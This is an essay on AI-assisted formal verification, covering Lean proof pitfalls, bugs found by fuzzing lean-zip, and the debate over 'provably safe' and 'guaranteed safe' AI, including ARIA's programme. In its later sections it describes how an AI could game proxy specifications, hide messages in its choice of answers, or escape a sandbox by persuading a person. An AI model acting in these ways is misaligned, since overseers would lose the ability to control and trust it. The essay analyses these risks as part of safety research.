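When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A company that wants to recheck a very long proof about its software may have the same problem.

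In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a joke proof of the same theorem, which the question about axioms would have exposed. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. These results contradict each other, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. The proof used an optional shortcut that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that shortcut as an extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on.

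Asking the first question seems to catch the most problems in practice. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard notes that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's check of its own 26 Lean files against all four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

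### Bugs outside the proof

Even a correct proof of the right theorem covers only part of what runs on a computer. The verified compression program lean-zip is a good example. Its theorem that decompression returns the original applies to data smaller than a gigabyte. (Two functions that do nothing would satisfy this theorem too, so lean-zip needs its other proofs about the compression format.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the program wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

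The more serious bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this.

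The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it request an impossible amount of memory and crash.

This is a good result for verification, since the proved part withstood an attack that broke the code around it. Tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, had shown the same pattern years earlier. Keles reports in a December 2025 post that random testing found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in Clang, but only two in CompCert, both in an unverified part. However, a lean-zip user would have been just as exposed to the runtime bug as a user of an unverified program. Anthropic's and DeepMind's proofs about machine code reduce this danger, but they still depend on a model of the processor and, in Anthropic's case, of the operating system.

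### Where testing does better

Kleppmann contrasts proofs with tests, but fuzzing, a form of testing, found the lean-zip bugs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing because it found real bugs in programs with millions of lines, while formal methods did not scale. He now thinks AI may let formal methods scale, and has started a new verification project.

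Keles supports formal verification too, but he argued in the December post that it can't replace testing. When a prover gets stuck, the theorem may be false or just hard to prove, and the failure doesn't show which. Random testing can show that it is false by finding a counterexample. Some properties also lack a usable mathematical model. For example, nobody has a good model of how fast a program will run on a particular processor, but anyone with that processor can measure it.

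He recommends combining the two methods. Developers write a simple version of a program and prove it correct, write a fast version for real use, and run both on the same random inputs to see whether the outputs match. Anthropic compared its verified Python interpreter with the standard one in much the same way.

In his November 2026 post, Keles adds that people can check a bug report far more easily than a claim of verification. A developer can reproduce the one failure a bug report describes, but a proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in any definition it relies on can make that claim worthless. When verification took years, the researchers' reputations and their colleagues' scrutiny gave outsiders some reason to trust the definitions. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which is far too much for colleagues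 to scrutinize in the same way. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the exact property they proved and everything they had to trust.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, recently had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including bugs that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they deny that it shows the toolkit is correct. Claude wrote the formal model by reading the code, and it may have left out an error case or made a false assumption about the order of events, in which case any proof would be about the model and not the program.

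They cite a test in which Claude had to model how Etcd, a widely used database, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

This doesn't make the 16 fixes less useful, because a developer can confirm each bug in the program itself. But Anthropic's developers would need good evidence that the model matches the toolkit's code before they could stop reading that code. Tolmach and Klaus would prefer a mechanical translation from code to model, ideally with a proof that the translator is correct. As an easier check, they suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

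## Does cheap verification bring provably safe AI closer?

Kleppmann's post is about software that AI writes, and he doesn't claim that anyone can prove an AI system itself safe. Proving that a compression library never crashes doesn't establish what the model that wrote it will do next. But other researchers hope to prove AI systems safe, and their plans also depend on cheap proofs.

### Two proposals for provable safety

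In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They start from "proof-carrying code", a 1990s idea in which a computer checks a program's proof before running the program, and would extend it to physical devices. A DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would contain electronics that check a proof before each action and erase their own cryptographic keys if someone tampers with them.

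The programs that run on this hardware would generally be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify. A neural network would discover an algorithm, and AI would then rewrite it as code with a proof. They worry that a network may need human-level intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. Other AI tools could instead extract the algorithm from the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more hopeful about networks doing the conversion themselves. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of what they know into code, but he supports this mainly by observing that people can do it a little and cats can't do it at all.

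Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. That is a good reason to want a proof, but a system isn't necessarily unsafe just because nobody has found one. The shortest proof may be impractically long, or the axioms may leave out a fact about the world that makes the violation impossible.

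The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in describing a broader family of approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
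- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable guarantee that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may allow for some risk. For a plan *π* and a set *W* of world models, it could take this form:

P*w*(harm | *π*) ≤ *ε* for every *w* in *W*

A proof that harm is impossible is the case where *ε* = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8, where people know how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Fuzzing reaches only level 4 or 5. They doubt that testing alone can be enough, because users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

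### Where cheaper proofs help

Both proposals share Kleppmann's basic design, in which a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the work of an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. (Lean's developers have already relaxed that rule with con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote.)

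In the guaranteed safe approach, the checker becomes part of a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI proposes an action along with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Making proofs easier to produce would make this much more practical, since Dalrymple and colleagues name the need for highly specialised labour as a major obstacle to strong verifiers. But the gatekeeper also needs a specification and a world model, which easier proofs don't provide.

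Compare a proof that a parser never crashes with a proof that an AI agent's plan harms nobody. Suppose the agent has to distribute a scarce medicine among hospitals. The proofs would have to assume the following:

| | The parser never crashes | The plan harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Crash" covers every kind of failure that matters | "Harm" covers every bad effect that matters, and the definition of causation is right |
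| Model | The models of the processor and operating system are accurate | The models of disease, transport, hospitals and human behaviour are accurate enough |
| Range of cases | Inputs stay below the size limit | The model includes every relevant way people and events could affect the plan |
| Execution | The computer runs the program that was checked, on working hardware | People and machines follow the plan, and the data on stocks and patients is correct |
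| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts only valid proofs |

AI has made the parser proof easier to produce because engineers had already written down most of what it assumes. For the plan, even defining harm is difficult. When a medicine is scarce, every plan leaves some patients without it, so the proof needs a baseline to measure harm against. One option is to limit the extra risk compared with the agent doing nothing, but then someone has to model what would have happened in that case.

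Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, when whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Proxies are easier to measure, but an AI can exploit them. If the specification for the medicine plan counted only late deliveries, the agent could meet it by cancelling deliveries to remote hospitals.

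People are similarly hard to represent in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. If the set leaves out something people really do, the guarantee may fail. If it includes everything people could conceivably do, such as a driver stealing the medicine, almost no plan will pass.

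Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use. He supports research on formal verification, but he declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal tools. He adds that a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers would be irrelevant, since computers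 round them.

In the comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of proposed projects, Omohundro gives a simple example of why such proofs are hard. A common way to bound a program's output is to track the range of values each quantity can take. If *f*(*x*) = *x* − *x* and *x* lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but the simplest version of the method treats the two *x*'s as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. In a large network, such errors can grow until the bound is useless. Better methods track how quantities are related, but another commenter points out that tracking every relationship takes exponential time.

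Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a world model moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers should require a proof of safety. Nobody knows what all human DNA does, so he thinks proving a new sequence harmless would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

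He wants AI to write verified software, as Kleppmann predicts it will, but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety. Ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using neural networks. Building AI only as a tool that answers questions isn't enough either, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

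### The strongest reply

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, concedes the point about weights in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She says the approach proves that a large model's outputs are safe according to the world model, and doesn't try to prove anything about the large model's internals. Omohundro agrees that bounding the behaviour of today's large networks is unlikely to be practical, and relies on the gatekeeper instead.

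Ammann also argues that a world model can be useful without being precise. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a safety proof can rely on this as long as it is true. The proof may not have to cover a long period either. Suppose an advanced AI controls a system, with a simpler, trusted controller as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over.

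Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences, not for a machine to work out which ones are safe. The proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else, which is a simple rule, much like the rule that a parser must not crash. This is much more feasible, but also more modest, than the design software described in the 2023 paper, which would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans".

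Ammann's best argument is that the approach doesn't have to work everywhere to be worth funding. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This answers the claim that the whole idea is hopeless, but the approach would still not cover many of the most worrying uses of AI.

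In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters call the approach necessary for all advanced AI when explaining why it matters, but describe it as narrow when asked if it is feasible. He called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also thought that planning to monitor a system while it runs would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

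Another commenter asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not manipulate people. Ammann's post has a partial answer. The AI could be required to prove that its solution is the only correct one, so that it can't send a hidden message through its choice among valid answers. It could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. But most practical problems, including the distribution of medicine, have many acceptable solutions. For these, Ammann would allow a looser limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

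### ARIA changes course

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against one of the proposed projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, and Ben Goldhaber accepted. To win, Goldhaber needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. He later put his chances below 10%, because he had expected a relevant project to start and none had.

The largest test of the wider approach was to come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

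ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a project to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. This was partly because companies had released powerful AI openly, which the original plan had assumed they might not do.

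Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The team still hopes to return to physical systems, but the programme ends in 2027. For now, the team is betting mainly on an idea close to Kleppmann's, that AI can make proofs about important software cheap.

### Verified software against AI-enabled attacks

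Tegmark and Omohundro recommended cybersecurity as an early step, because it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. The need for better security has grown since then. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, and they need to find only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois sells verification work, so it has an interest in this argument, but attackers do have this advantage.

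Before the large proofs of October 2026, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimated how much software such a defence could cover. The limited data, mostly from seL4, suggest that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. If AI makes the work *s* times faster, a program of *n* lines needs about this many person-years:

(20 / *s*) × (*n* / 10,000)²

The essay considers a speed-up of 3 to 10 times most plausible over the next few years, and suggests some widely used programs to start with. The formula gives these costs:

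| Program | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | Person-years with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (runs virtual machines) | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib (compression) | 55,000 | 605 | about 60 |
| libcurl (data transfer) | 149,000 | about 4,400 | about 440 |
| KVM (runs virtual machines) | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | about 4,900 | about 490 |

These figures exclude the work of writing the specifications. Even with the tenfold speed-up, verifying Linux's roughly 40 million lines of code would take tens of millions of person-years.

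The estimates are probably too high now, judging by how little human work the Signal and Anthropic proofs took, although most of those proofs cover small programs or rule out only crashes. The square law is also uncertain because it rests largely on one project that people verified by hand. If developers can split a program into ten equal parts and verify each one separately, the total under the same law is a tenth as large.

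ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. If a person-year costs £150,000, £3 million pays for 20 person-years, a third of the 60 estimated for verifying zlib with a tenfold speed-up. So the teams need small verification targets or much more help from AI than the essay's prediction assumed.

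Companies also have to adopt the verified code. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people use it. To switch to it, developers would have to rewrite applications built for OpenSSL, its popular rival, because the two offer different functions to other programs. Operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to install even urgent security fixes. In some cases, rewriting old code in a language that prevents memory errors may be a better use of money than formal verification, but the essay doesn't compare the two.

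Even if proofs were widely adopted, attackers would still have other methods. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* argues that verified software would let defenders concentrate on those methods and make a successful attack more expensive.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security, but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda", though it can be part of one. One commenter replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and that a stolen model could undo the precautions of the company that built it. Some of ARIA's new projects aim to contain AI agents. Without understanding any of an agent's weights, engineers could prove that it has no way out of its sandbox through the software, but that proof wouldn't stop the agent from persuading a person to let it out.
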